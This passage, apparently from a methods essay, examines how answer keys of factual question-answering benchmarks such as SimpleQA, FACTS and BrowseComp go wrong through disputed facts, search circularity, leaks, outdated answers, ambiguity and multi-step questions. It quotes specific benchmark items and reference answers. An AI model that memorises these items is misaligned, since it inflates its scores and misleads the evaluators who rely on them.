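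1 June is more likely to be right because the navy kept the record of Nixon's service, and both its transcript and its written account give that date. 6 June could easily be a slip, since Americans write 1 June 1966 as 6/1/66. Counting the websites that give each date is a poor way to choose between them, because the sites may have copied their dates. The Nixon Library's page agrees with the navy, but it refers readers to the navy's biography for his full record and may have taken the date from there, so it adds little evidence. The sites that give 6 June may also have copied one another.

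SimpleQA's rules could have let either date into the key. Two trainers who found 6 June on different sites would have agreed with each other and satisfied the two-website rule. Chinese SimpleQA's check would reject the item if the search returned both dates, but if it returned only pages with 6 June, the model would approve that date. The FACTS Parametric annotators would probably mark either date as disputed, and could then correct the item or drop it. Haas and colleagues' procedure also allows a correction or a removal.

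Storing 1 June is the best repair here. Accepting both dates would mark what is probably a mistake as correct, and dropping the item would discard a question that has a good answer. Dropping every question on which websites conflict would also favour facts that few people have written about, for which errors are hardest to detect. A fact that appears on only one page can't conflict with anything, while a well-documented fact may be dropped because one page copied it wrongly.

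For some disputed questions, no record settles the answer. The benchmark *Blind Men and the Elephant* keeps such questions and stores several answers for each. One question is what cause of death news accounts gave for Jeff Hanneman, Slayer's guitarist. The benchmark accepts both alcohol-related cirrhosis and liver failure following a spider bite, and its preferred response first states that reports conflict. This tests whether a model can identify a disagreement, which a single reference answer can't do.

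But reports sometimes conflict even when the facts are clear. Another item in the same benchmark asks how many days passed between the sentencing of the kidnapper Ariel Castro and his suicide in prison, and accepts both 35 and 33. The court sentenced him on 1 August 2013 and he died on 3 September, so the answer is 33. Accepting both numbers is fair if the question is what the reports gave, but a benchmark that asked for the true number should accept only 33.

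### Do near-perfect scores with search prove the key?

Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores for models with search. Because these models can look things up, their agreement with the answer key seems to be strong evidence that few of the reference answers are wrong.

The argument works for some errors. If a trainer had typed 1913 instead of 1931, a model with search would answer 1931 and be marked wrong, so a near-perfect score means the key can contain only a few such errors.

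Web search makes it more likely that the model and the answer key share errors. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reference answers are false. For 30 of them, the false answer comes from a page that also tops the search results, so the model repeats it and is marked correct. For the other 10, the model finds the right answer and is marked wrong. If it also misses 10 items whose reference answers are correct, it scores 98%. Treating this score as a limit on the key's errors would imply that at most 2% of the reference answers are false, when 4% are.

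SimpleQA's trainers used Wikipedia for most items, and a search engine will often return the same article. Copies of the article on other sites make this problem worse. One SimpleQA item concerns a remark that Barack Obama made to the magazine *Christianity Today*. Its links include Wikipedia's article on Obama, a page on a fan wiki, and a file on a server of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Judging by its name, that file is a copy of an Obama page that somebody used to test loading speed. The three websites may therefore contain only one account of the remark.

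Haas and colleagues also made high scores with search more likely by removing or correcting items on which search-equipped models and the linked pages disagreed. Models that search in much the same way will naturally agree with the resulting answers.

Chinese SimpleQA has a similar circularity. He et al. checked its answers with a search system built with LlamaIndex, and later gave models a system built with the same software to measure how much retrieval helps. With retrieval, the F-score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, more than tripled, and its gap to GPT-4o shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. Much of this gain is surely real, since the pages contain facts that a small model can't store, but some may exist because the benchmark includes only items whose answers this kind of search had supported.

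A model may also find the benchmark itself. SimpleQA Verified is public, so a search for one of its questions may return a copy with the reference answer attached. The model would then score a point even if the answer were false. Leaks can raise closed-book scores too. Epoch AI suspects that the training data of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, an Alibaba model, included questions or answers from SimpleQA Verified. Epoch AI lets readers view questions and answers from its test runs but blocks bots from those pages.

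Cheng and colleagues keep about half of the FACTS questions private, which limits leaks and provides a way to detect them. If a model with search did much better on the public half than on an equally hard private half, it would probably be finding the published answers online.

To test the key, a benchmark's makers could block copies of the benchmark and the pages it links to, then have a model search again. If the model still reached the same answers from other sources, the evidence for the key would be much stronger. The makers could then check a random sample of the matching answers against original records, such as Nixon's service transcript. This would also catch errors that have spread across many websites.

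### Broken links and blocked crawlers

The links in a benchmark item are meant to let later checkers confirm the answer. Haas and colleagues found invalid or irrelevant links in SimpleQA, including one to an NFT (a digital collectible), and removed or corrected them.

A dead link is weak evidence against an answer, because websites move pages and people make mistakes when copying addresses. SimpleQA has an item about how much a surgeon had to pay the son of Stella Obasanjo, a former first lady of Nigeria, after being held responsible for her death. One of its links, to a newspaper article, ends in a stray closing bracket. That may be enough to break the link, but the article may still support the answer.

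A live link can be worse than a dead one because it looks reassuring. The page may be on the right topic without containing the fact, or its owner may have edited it since the trainer read it. A checker therefore has to open the page and find the sentence that supports the answer. Chinese SimpleQA instructs GPT-4o to quote the relevant passage whenever it approves an item. Saving that passage and the date with the item would help later checkers if the page changes or disappears.

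Haas and colleagues also removed 809 items for a reason unrelated to accuracy, cutting the set by 30%, from 2,664 items to 1,855. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which parts of a site they may collect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each offer settings that let publishers limit how the companies use their content, including for training models. Many SimpleQA questions concern obscure facts that may appear on only a few websites, so Haas and colleagues dropped every question with a link to a publisher that had adopted such controls.

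Removing questions whose source pages block crawlers makes the benchmark fairer to models whose developers respect those blocks, as these models are less likely to have trained on the pages. But it does nothing to correct the key, because a person can still open a blocked page and confirm the answer. It may also make the remaining answers harder to check independently. If news sites block crawlers more often than encyclopedias do, the remaining questions will rely more on encyclopedias. Haas and colleagues found that established encyclopedias dominate the remaining links, and they take this as a sign that the sources are credible and varied. It is better evidence of credibility than of variety, since encyclopedias often draw on one another.

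### Answers that go out of date

A web search confirms an answer only as of the day someone runs it. For example, an item might ask for the longest bridge in the county around Tarnholt, and every source might give the Orrin Bridge. If the county later opens a longer one, the reference answer becomes wrong.

The four benchmarks try to prevent this by rejecting questions with unstable answers. Questions about who currently holds an office are easy to spot. Questions about records and totals are harder to spot because their answers can stay the same for years. One published FACTS Parametric question is "cristian mijares record", and the key gives the boxer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The benchmark's rules require facts that are fixed or tied to a date in the question. This question has no date, so the key will be wrong if Mijares fights again.

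The raters for FACTS Search had to predict whether an answer would change within five years, and some of their predictions will be wrong. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of changing in any year, about 49 of every 1,000 would be out of date after five years.

Outdated answers in the key also affect models unequally. A model with older training data may give the old answer and score the point, while a newer model gives the current one and loses it. A model with search is even more likely to lose the point, because it will usually find the latest answer.

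The best protection against answers that change over time is to put the date in the question. New construction can't change the answer to "Which was the longest bridge in the county in 2020?", for example. But an organisation may revise its figures for a past year, so dated questions still need later checks.

Makers can also store the date they last checked each item and repeat the search on a random sample every year. If a search contradicts the key, the checker should look at the dates of the sources before calling the original answer wrong. If the answer was right when the trainer wrote it, adding a date to the question is usually enough. An answer that was never right needs replacing.

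### When the answer must be hard to find

A closed-book benchmark is easier to check when a simple search returns the answer, and the model can't use that search during the test. A benchmark that tests searching needs answers that are harder to find. If the first page of results displays the answer, the model only has to copy it, and the score is weak evidence of whether it can choose good search terms or combine information from several pages.

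Cheng and colleagues therefore told the FACTS Search question writers to avoid answers that appear on the first page of a single search, or to choose facts that no page states word for word. The writers also had to confirm that Gemini 1.5, the public Gemini model at the time, couldn't answer the question using search. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test for models that browse the web, likewise requires answers that are hard to find.

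This makes the key harder to check. When a search-equipped model disagrees with the SimpleQA Verified key, the conflict is a useful warning, because the model usually finds the right page. On a hard search benchmark, a mismatch may only mean that the model failed. FACTS Search includes a group of 932 questions that were not initially filtered for difficulty, yet the Gemini models of the time answered only 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. A checker who treated every mismatch as a possible fault in the key would have had to review more than half of that group.

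Human raters have a similar difficulty. After a few minutes of searching, a rater may find nothing and reject a sound item, or find a page that seems to fit and approve a false one. The question writer can reduce both risks by recording which pages they used and what they took from each. Raters can then check every step, but they should also search without the record, because the writer may have missed a second correct answer.

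## Questions with more than one correct answer

When a question has a second correct answer that the key leaves out, a model can lose the point for giving it, even if the reference answer is true and easy to find on the web. Checking the reference answer again won't help, because the fault is in the question.

### A definition of ambiguity

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle misleading documents, defines scope as the set of details that fixes an answer, such as the entity, time and place. A question can be ambiguous when its scope is incomplete. For example, a question about the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015 has a complete scope. Without the date, readers have to supply one, and different dates can give different answers.

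A question is unambiguous if it has the same single correct answer at every scope a reasonable reader might supply. A question is ambiguous if two reasonable scopes give different answers, or if one scope gives several. Different wordings of the same answer count as one answer.

Whether a question is ambiguous depends largely on which readings of it count as reasonable. Hardly anyone would call a question about the mayor of London ambiguous, even though there is also a London in Ontario.

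Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, use a narrower definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, because the Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe all at once. This definition is sensible for a chatbot deciding whether to ask users what they meant, but it is too narrow for checking an answer key. If the key lists Rome and the model answers Italy, the model may lose the point even though both answers are true.

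A disputed fact, such as the date when Nixon left the Naval Reserve, is a separate fault, because rewording the question doesn't settle it.

### Five kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | Who played Annie? | The actresses in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions |
| Unstated time or place | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | The American and British air dates |
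| Unstated measure | How big can this plant become? | Its height and its diameter |
| Unstated level of detail | Where is the Colosseum? | Rome, Italy, Europe |
| Several true answers | In what year did the Pacific National Exhibition show John Lennon's Rolls-Royce? | 2014 and 2015 |

The Annie and MasterChef Junior examples come from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). The plant example comes from *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of questions about images. The Rolls-Royce question paraphrases a SimpleQA item.

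The repair depends on why the question has more than one correct answer. If the referent, time, place or measure is missing, the question needs a few more words. If the level of detail is missing, the fullest answer includes the others, so a model can match the key by giving that one. For example, "Rome, Italy" matches a key of either "Rome" or "Italy". If no detail is missing but several answers are true, the question has to ask for one of them or for all of them.

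A question can leave several things unspecified. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a benchmark question that does not specify which championship it means, what counts as rich, or when. The answer key gives Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is English football's second division, where Leicester played in the 2023–24 season while Manchester City was in the Premier League, so GPT-4o's answer fits the question at least as well as the key's.

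Questions written by a program often lack necessary details. In the audit of questions about images, 59% of the questions in one benchmark and 47% in another were ambiguous, and in both the missing detail was most often about place. The auditors attribute this mostly to templates and automatic conversion from databases, which drop the qualifiers that made the original fact precise. Their figure for places includes questions that leave open only whether to name a region or a country, so some of these would count as clear under Lee and colleagues' definition.

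### Three cases from SimpleQA

Whether a question counts as ambiguous depends on the definition used. One of OpenAI's own examples asks where the Obamas met, which could be answered with Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin. The two answers are compatible, so Lee and colleagues would call the question unambiguous. If the answer key listed only Chicago and a model named the firm, SimpleQA's grading rules would point to "not attempted", since the response neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. But a grader might well choose "incorrect" by mistake.

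A question about the distance between two cities is ambiguous under either definition, because the road distance and the flying distance are different numbers and each is wrong if the question is about the other.

John Lennon's Rolls-Royce appeared at the exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Both years are correct under the same reading of the question, so the question is unambiguous by Lee and colleagues' definition, but a key that lists only one year is incomplete. If the key lists 2014, a model that knows only about 2014 earns the point, and a model that knows only about 2015 loses it. A model that knows about both and answers "2014 and 2015" may also lose it, because the SimpleQA grader's instructions treat a list with an extra name as incorrect.

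A key with only one answer per question would cause some correct answers to all three questions to be marked wrong, but only the distance question meets the narrower definition. Anyone checking a key therefore needs the wider definition.

### AmbigQA and the scoring of several answers

The best-known study of ambiguous questions is AmbigQA (Min et al., 2020), which used 14,042 items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, so that every new version had a single answer. Other workers then checked the results. More than half of the questions were ambiguous.

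An ambiguous question can have many readings. In a random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, Su and Cardie counted 575 ambiguous ones, which crowdworkers had rewritten as 2,460 precise questions, an average of 4.3 each.

AmbigQA expects a model to return all the answers, so it cannot mark a response simply right or wrong. Min and colleagues count how many of the model's answers match the key and compute two shares:

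- Precision = matching answers / answers the model gave
- Recall = matching answers / answers in the key

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is also called F1, but it grades a single response, whereas SimpleQA's F1-score summarises a whole benchmark. If the key lists 2014 and 2015, a model that answers only 2014 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. A model that answers 2014, 2015 and 2016 has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. The second response scores higher despite including a false year, which is questionable for a test of factual accuracy.

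A stricter version also requires the model to write the precise question that goes with each answer, and gives less credit for a match if that question differs from the crowdworkers' version. This lowers the score of a model that finds the right numbers but attaches them to the wrong readings of the question.

The figure of "more than half" depends on how hard people look for other readings. Huang and colleagues decided against using the crowdworkers' labels as a general standard, because different workers applied different thresholds and the instruction to list every plausible answer produced very fine distinctions. Lee and colleagues found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but whose answers differed only in how specific they were. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers include a peak, a state and a country.

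Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for unclear questions in four benchmarks. It flagged between 16% of questions (in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions) and 53% (in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions). But the model was right on only 77% of 150 questions labelled by an expert. If it were wrong on 23% of clear questions, it would flag 23% of a benchmark that had no unclear questions, which is more than it flagged in TriviaQA. The 16% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many TriviaQA questions are unclear.

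### Confidence when several answers are right

A second correct answer also distorts tests of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking models the same SimpleQA question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared.

Suppose a model gives each of the two correct years for Lennon's Rolls-Royce about half the time, so its measured confidence is about 50%. If the key lists only one year, the model's most common answer will match the key on about half of such questions, and the model will look perfectly calibrated. But all its answers are correct, so both its measured confidence and its measured accuracy are too low.

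*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect with 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers. Many ask the model to name one person who received a certain award within a range of years, so widening the range adds correct answers without changing the type of question.

Their example compares two questions about painkillers. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model correctly answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 attempts, so its confidence, measured as the share of attempts that agree, is 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it is also right in 18 of 20 attempts, but it answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, so its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

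The same pattern held across the benchmark. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average confidence by this measure fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Its confidence fell nearly three times as much as that of the 8B version. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that a larger model has learned more of the right answers, so its attempts are spread over them.

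To address this, they added up the probabilities of the different answers the model gave, instead of looking at just one answer. They judged each method by how often a correct response got higher confidence than a wrong one. On a mixture of all four question types, this happened 76.7% of the time with the sum and 75.3% with the best existing method. The gain was small, and it was not statistically significant on questions with a single answer.

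Low confidence is a limited sign of a faulty item, because disagreement between a model's attempts can mean that the model doesn't know the answer, that the question has several readings, or that several answers are true. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six measures of uncertainty and found that they predict errors better on clear questions than on questions with several plausible answers. The measures were also poor at detecting ambiguity. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, disagreement between attempts separated ambiguous questions from clear ones 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

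A model may often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question without considering the others, so its attempts agree. *MAQA* (2024) reports that measures of uncertainty deteriorated much more on questions that ask for several answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones. An auditor who looks for unstable answers will therefore probably find questions with several true answers more easily than questions with a missing detail. For questions with a missing detail, it is better to have someone search for rival answers, as the raters of FACTS Search do.

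### Four ways to repair an item

Suppose an item asks for the distance between two invented neighbouring towns, Tarnholt and Velmarsh. The key gives 48 kilometres, the distance by road, but a model answers "31 km", the distance by air.

| Remedy | Question after the repair | Key | Grade for "31 km" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How far is Tarnholt from Velmarsh? | 48 km | Incorrect |
| Delete | None | None | None |
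| Rewrite | How far is Tarnholt from Velmarsh by road? | 48 km | Incorrect |
| List all answers | How far is Tarnholt from Velmarsh? | 48 km by road, or 31 km by air | Correct |
| Split | How far is it by road? How far is it by air? | 48 km; 31 km | Correct for the question by air |

Rewriting is usually the best way to fix a question that lacks a detail, because the benchmark keeps the item and the required answer becomes clear. Huang and colleagues tested this on a large scale by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the unclear questions from the four benchmarks while keeping the reference answers. Each model then answered the questions that the other had rewritten. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and Gemini's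 score on TriviaQA fell by 1.6 points.

However, the rewriters could see the reference answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can strongly hint at its answer without using any of the same words.

A worse side effect of showing rewriters the reference answer is that they may change a question to fit a wrong answer. One of the flagged TriviaQA questions asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The reference answer is Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Wagner. These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. A rewriter who has to keep Mendelssohn as the answer will drop the second title, which fixes the question. But if the question had given only the second title, the reference answer would be wrong, and a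 rewriter with the same instructions would have to change the question to fit it. So somebody should check the reference answer before rewriting the question.

Rewriting a question can also introduce a new claim. If the question asks when the exhibition *first* showed Lennon's car, the answer 2014 is correct only if there was no earlier showing. "Name one year in which the exhibition showed the car" is safer, provided the key accepts both years.

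Listing all the correct answers suits questions that have several. The list has to be complete, because a model loses the point if its correct answer is missing. Making it complete takes work. Wang and colleagues had ten experts check the facts behind their lists by hand, which removed 19% of the subjects that had passed the automatic filters. Longer lists also seem to make questions easier, as Llama's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%.

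When a question leaves out a detail, a bare list of accepted answers can also give credit for a false statement. If the key accepts 48 and 31, for example, a model that wrongly answers "48 km by air" gets the point. The key has to store which reading of the question each number belongs to, and the grader has to check the number and the reading together. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) does this for unclear finance questions, storing a reference answer for each reading and also scoring the basis stated in the response.

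Splitting an ambiguous question into precise ones avoids the problem, since each new question has one answer, but it gives ambiguous questions more weight. If a benchmark adopted the precise versions of the questions in Su and Cardie's sample, the 575 ambiguous questions would become 2,460, while the 425 clear ones would stay the same. The ambiguous questions' share of the score would rise from 57.5% to 85%. The new questions would also overlap heavily in the knowledge they test.

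Deleting the question is the easiest remedy, and Haas and colleagues mostly did this when they reconciled the sources of non-numeric items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score rose from 54.0 to 56.1 at that step, though some of the increase may come from the answers they corrected at the same time.

### The argument for deleting ambiguous questions

The case for deletion rests on four premises:

1. A closed-book score should depend on what a model knows.
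2. On an ambiguous question, the grade also depends on which reading the model chooses.
3. The model has no way to tell which reading the question's writer had in mind.
4. The benchmark has enough clear questions to give a precise score without the ambiguous ones.

If all four hold, ambiguous questions add noise and nothing else, and the makers should remove them.

There is good evidence that how a question is read affects grades. For the stronger models that Su and Cardie tested, accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, although ambiguous questions could also be harder for other reasons. Rankings can change too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items that test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement, and found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. After they removed the ambiguous items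 and corrected the labels, MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, behind larger models it had outranked.

Seo and colleagues made both changes at once, so the new ranking doesn't show the effect of deletion alone. MiniCheck had the best score of the nine models on the ambiguous items, 30.9 against 9.4 for OpenAI's o1, which suggests that these items had been helping its ranking. But the reviewers only looked at items on which at least one of four strong models had contradicted the label, so models similar to those four were bound to do badly on them.

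The weakest premise is that a model can't determine what the question's writer meant. People who ask how far one town is from the next usually want the distance by road, and a model can reasonably infer this from how people ask such questions. Deleting a question makes more sense when two readings are about equally natural, or when the answer key lists only one of several correct answers, as with Lennon's car.

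Whether enough clear questions remain after the faulty ones are removed depends on the benchmark. Removing every item with a known fault would hardly change the size of SimpleQA but would cut Natural Questions by more than half.

The main objection to excluding ambiguous questions is that real users ask them. Natural Questions consists of real searches, and more than half of them were ambiguous. A benchmark without such questions overstates how well a model will serve people who don't phrase their questions as precisely as a quiz writer. This objection doesn't refute the argument for excluding ambiguous questions, but that argument depends on the premise that the score should measure knowledge. If the score is supposed to predict how useful a model is to its users, the benchmark should include them.

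For a closed-book test such as SimpleQA, I would judge the argument sound where neither reading dominates and a rewrite is impractical.

Benchmark makers can keep the questions they remove in another set, store an answer for each reading, and report the score on that set separately.

### When the model asks what the user meant

A model can also respond to an ambiguous question by asking for the missing detail. SimpleQA gives no credit for this. The grader's instructions include the reply "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" as an example of "not attempted".

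The table shows how three sets of grading rules apply to the question about Tarnholt and Velmarsh, with 48 km as the key. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no single answer.

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48 km" | Correct | Correct | Fail |
| "31 km" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Fail |
| "Do you mean by road or by air?" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Pass |
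| "48 km by road, 31 km by air" | Correct or incorrect | Correct or not attempted | Pass |

The last response is arguably the best one, but the SimpleQA rules don't clearly cover it. It contains the reference answer and nothing false, so it should probably count as correct, but the original grader might treat the second number as a contradiction. Haas and colleagues told their grader to mark a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without settling on one. This rule stops models from earning points by listing guesses, but the grader could easily apply it to an honest answer that covers both readings.

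AbstentionBench's rules have the opposite weakness. If a question asks for a distance without specifying which kind, a model that gives only the road distance, which most people want, fails because it didn't mention the other reading.

SimpleQA's F1-score also favours guessing over asking for clarification, since a guess raises o1-preview's expected score if it has a better than 23% chance of being right. If the readings of a question are equally likely and the model knows the answer under each, guessing is the better choice until there are five or more readings, because with four the chance of matching the answer key is still 25%.

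Models have probably lost few points for asking clarifying questions so far, because they seldom ask them. Su and Cardie tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, and found that at most about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions included a clarifying question. Yet most of the models recognised ambiguous questions fairly often when told to look for them, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, though they didn't test this. If so, benchmarks that give no credit for a clarifying question add to the pressure to answer directly.

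In a fairer test, the model would get an answer to its clarifying question, and only its final response would be graded. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions that could be used for this, each with its possible answers and a suitable clarifying question. The test should also include clear questions and penalise models that ask for clarification on them. Otherwise a model could do well by always asking for clarification, and most of the models in Su and Cardie's study were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones.

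## Questions that need several steps

Most of the questions discussed so far ask for a single fact. A multi-step question requires finding or combining two or more facts in sequence. Its reference answer depends on each of those facts and on how the writer combined them, so it has more possible sources of error.

### What counts as a step

One SimpleQA Verified item asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry. The reference answer is 30 years. A model can work this out by recalling that Watts was born in 1817 and Terry in 1847, then subtracting.

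A long question may need only one fact. For example, one item asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a university basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. The name, team and season only identify the number, which appears in one line of a statistics table.

Whether a question needs arithmetic is separate from how many facts it needs. A question that supplies two birth years and asks for the difference needs arithmetic but no outside facts. A question about where Ellen Terry's first husband was born needs two facts, his name and his birthplace, but no arithmetic. A question about the age gap between Terry and her first husband needs both outside facts and arithmetic.

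The number of steps also depends on the model's training data. If that data includes a biography with a sentence stating that Watts was thirty years older than his wife, a model that has memorized the sentence can answer in one step.

Haas and colleagues used a language model to label the items in SimpleQA Verified, and it classified 7.3% as multi-step and 3.7% as needing reasoning. The labels are only a rough guide. The paper's own example of reasoning is calculating the difference between two dates, yet the Watts and Terry item is labeled multi-step but not reasoning. An item about which famous drummer opened a certain taco restaurant in 2004 is labeled reasoning, although it seems to need only one fact. The groups are also small. With 37 reasoning items, a single wrong label or key moves a model's score on that group by 2.7 points.

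### How errors add up

Suppose each fact behind an answer key is right 97% of the time, roughly the rate that the third-trainer check by Wei and colleagues suggests for SimpleQA. If a reference answer depends on three such facts and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 91.3% of the time. About one key in eleven would be wrong, compared with one in 33 for questions that need one fact.

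Errors need not be independent. If each of three facts has a 3% error rate, the errors spoil 9% of the items when they never fall on the same item, but only 3% when they always do, perhaps because the writer took all three facts from one unreliable page. The share of correct keys is therefore between 91% and 97%, and independent errors give a result close to the bottom of that range.

| Facts needed | Errors always on the same items | Independent errors | Errors never on the same item |
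|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97.0% | 97% |
| 2 | 97% | 94.1% | 94% |
| 3 | 97% | 91.3% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 85.9% | 85% |
| 10 | 97% | 73.7% | 70% |

The table is based on the assumption that one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong. This is nearly always true when each fact leads to the next. A writer who has the wrong husband for Ellen Terry will almost certainly give the wrong birthplace for him too. In arithmetic, though, errors sometimes cancel out. Someone who dates both births a year late still gets the correct age gap of 30 years.

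Checking the facts one at a time reduces the number of wrong keys. If each fact is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, 91.3% of three-fact keys are right. If a checker then finds and corrects half of the wrong facts, each fact is right 98.5% of the time, and the share of right keys rises to 95.6%.

### Questions written backwards from the answer

Many recent multi-step questions start from clues. The best-known set is OpenAI's BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions. Its writers each chose a person, place or thing, picked several properties that together identify it, and asked for the thing that has them all (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*). One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement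 for more than three decades.

A checker can fairly easily confirm that a proposed series fits by looking up each clue. Confirming that no other series fits is much harder, because in principle the checker has to go through every short-lived series of the decade and find a clue that rules it out.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, a report on two AI models trained to search the web, describe the problem with sets. Each clue *i* leaves a set of candidates, C*ᵢ*, and the question is sound only if exactly one candidate *t* is in all of them:

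C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ = {*t*}

The example question asks for the release year of a film whose cast includes the lead of *Locke* (Tom Hardy), the actor who played Churchill in *Darkest Hour* (Gary Oldman) and the actor who played Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job* (Michael Caine). The answer is 2012, the year of *The Dark Knight Rises*. Any two of the clues also fit films from other years.

| Actors identified | Another film that fits | Year |
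|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Oldman | *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* | 2011 |
| Hardy and Caine | *Inception* | 2010 |
| Oldman and Caine | *Batman Begins* | 2005 |
| All three | None | |

This question is unusually easy to check because every actor has a published filmography, so a checker can compare three finite lists. Most clues have no such list. For example, nobody publishes a list of actors whose fathers worked in law enforcement, so failing to find another actor who fits is weak evidence that there isn't one.

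*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 423 questions from four benchmarks so that a fixed collection of 553 million documents could answer them. A question could pass only if AI checkers found evidence that each plausible rival answer failed at least one clue; finding no evidence either way was not enough. In two of the four benchmarks, whose questions ask for complete lists or for totals, about 35% of the steps served only to exclude candidates. A key that records only why the right answer fits would lack the evidence against rival answers. When no document lists all the candidates, the researchers call their result a best-effort judgment, not a proof.

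### What audits of BrowseComp found

BrowseComp's writers tested the difficulty of each question by making sure that another person could not answer it within ten minutes and that several OpenAI systems of the time failed. Neither test shows that the writer's answer is right.

The blind re-answering that OpenAI used for SimpleQA is also much less useful here. In a test reported in the *LiveBrowseComp* paper (2026), people tried BrowseComp questions using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 30%. For the other 70%, a checker would have no second answer to compare with the key. The practical alternative is to check whether the reference answer fits each clue.

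Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked BrowseComp questions clue by clue to build *BrowseComp-Plus*, which pairs the questions with a fixed collection of documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find a web page supporting each clue. This produced usable evidence for 1,005 of the 1,266 questions. Fourteen university students then marked the passages supporting each clue and judged whether the evidence was enough to answer the whole question. If it wasn't, they searched for at least another 20 minutes. The students' work took more than 400 hours, or roughly 24 minutes per question, and 830 questions passed.

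Only some of the 175 rejected questions were faulty. The most common reason for rejection was that the students could not find enough evidence in a reasonable time. The researchers also dropped 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, which a fixed collection of documents can't supply. Some questions were plainly wrong. One asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Another 13 had ambiguous or multiple answers. For example, one asked for the username of a story's author, but the story credited three.

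Because the students started from the reference answer, they would find a second one only by luck. A later audit suggests that they missed several. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, present a method that splits a question into separate checks, one for each requirement. A model proposes several answers, searches for evidence, and labels each check as supported, contradicted or not found. The researchers applied it to 200 randomly chosen BrowseComp-Plus questions in two ways:

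- They looked for questions on which the model gave the reference answer but could not confirm one of the clues.
- They looked for questions on which several different answers passed every check.

Two of the researchers then inspected each suspicious question separately, and counted it as faulty only if both agreed. They found ten faulty questions.

| What was wrong | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
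| A clue was false or sources disagreed about it | 4 | Change the question |
| Different answers fitted every clue | 3 | Accept each of them |
| The right person or place had several names | 3 | Accept each name |

One of the ten questions has the same kind of fault that the BrowseComp-Plus team found in the question about the book. It asks for an animated film discussed in an article whose author once received a particular architecture medal, but the article's author and the medallist are different people with the same name. Another question describes a writer whose papers a library bought, and asks for her book about an addictive substance made from a flower. The key had only *In the Arms of Morpheus*, but she had also written *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon*.

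None of the ten repairs replaced a false reference answer, which may reflect the method more than the benchmark. If the key holds a false answer and the model finds only the true one, neither search flags the question. The repair rate of ten in 200, or 5% (95% interval about 3% to 9%), is best treated as a minimum.

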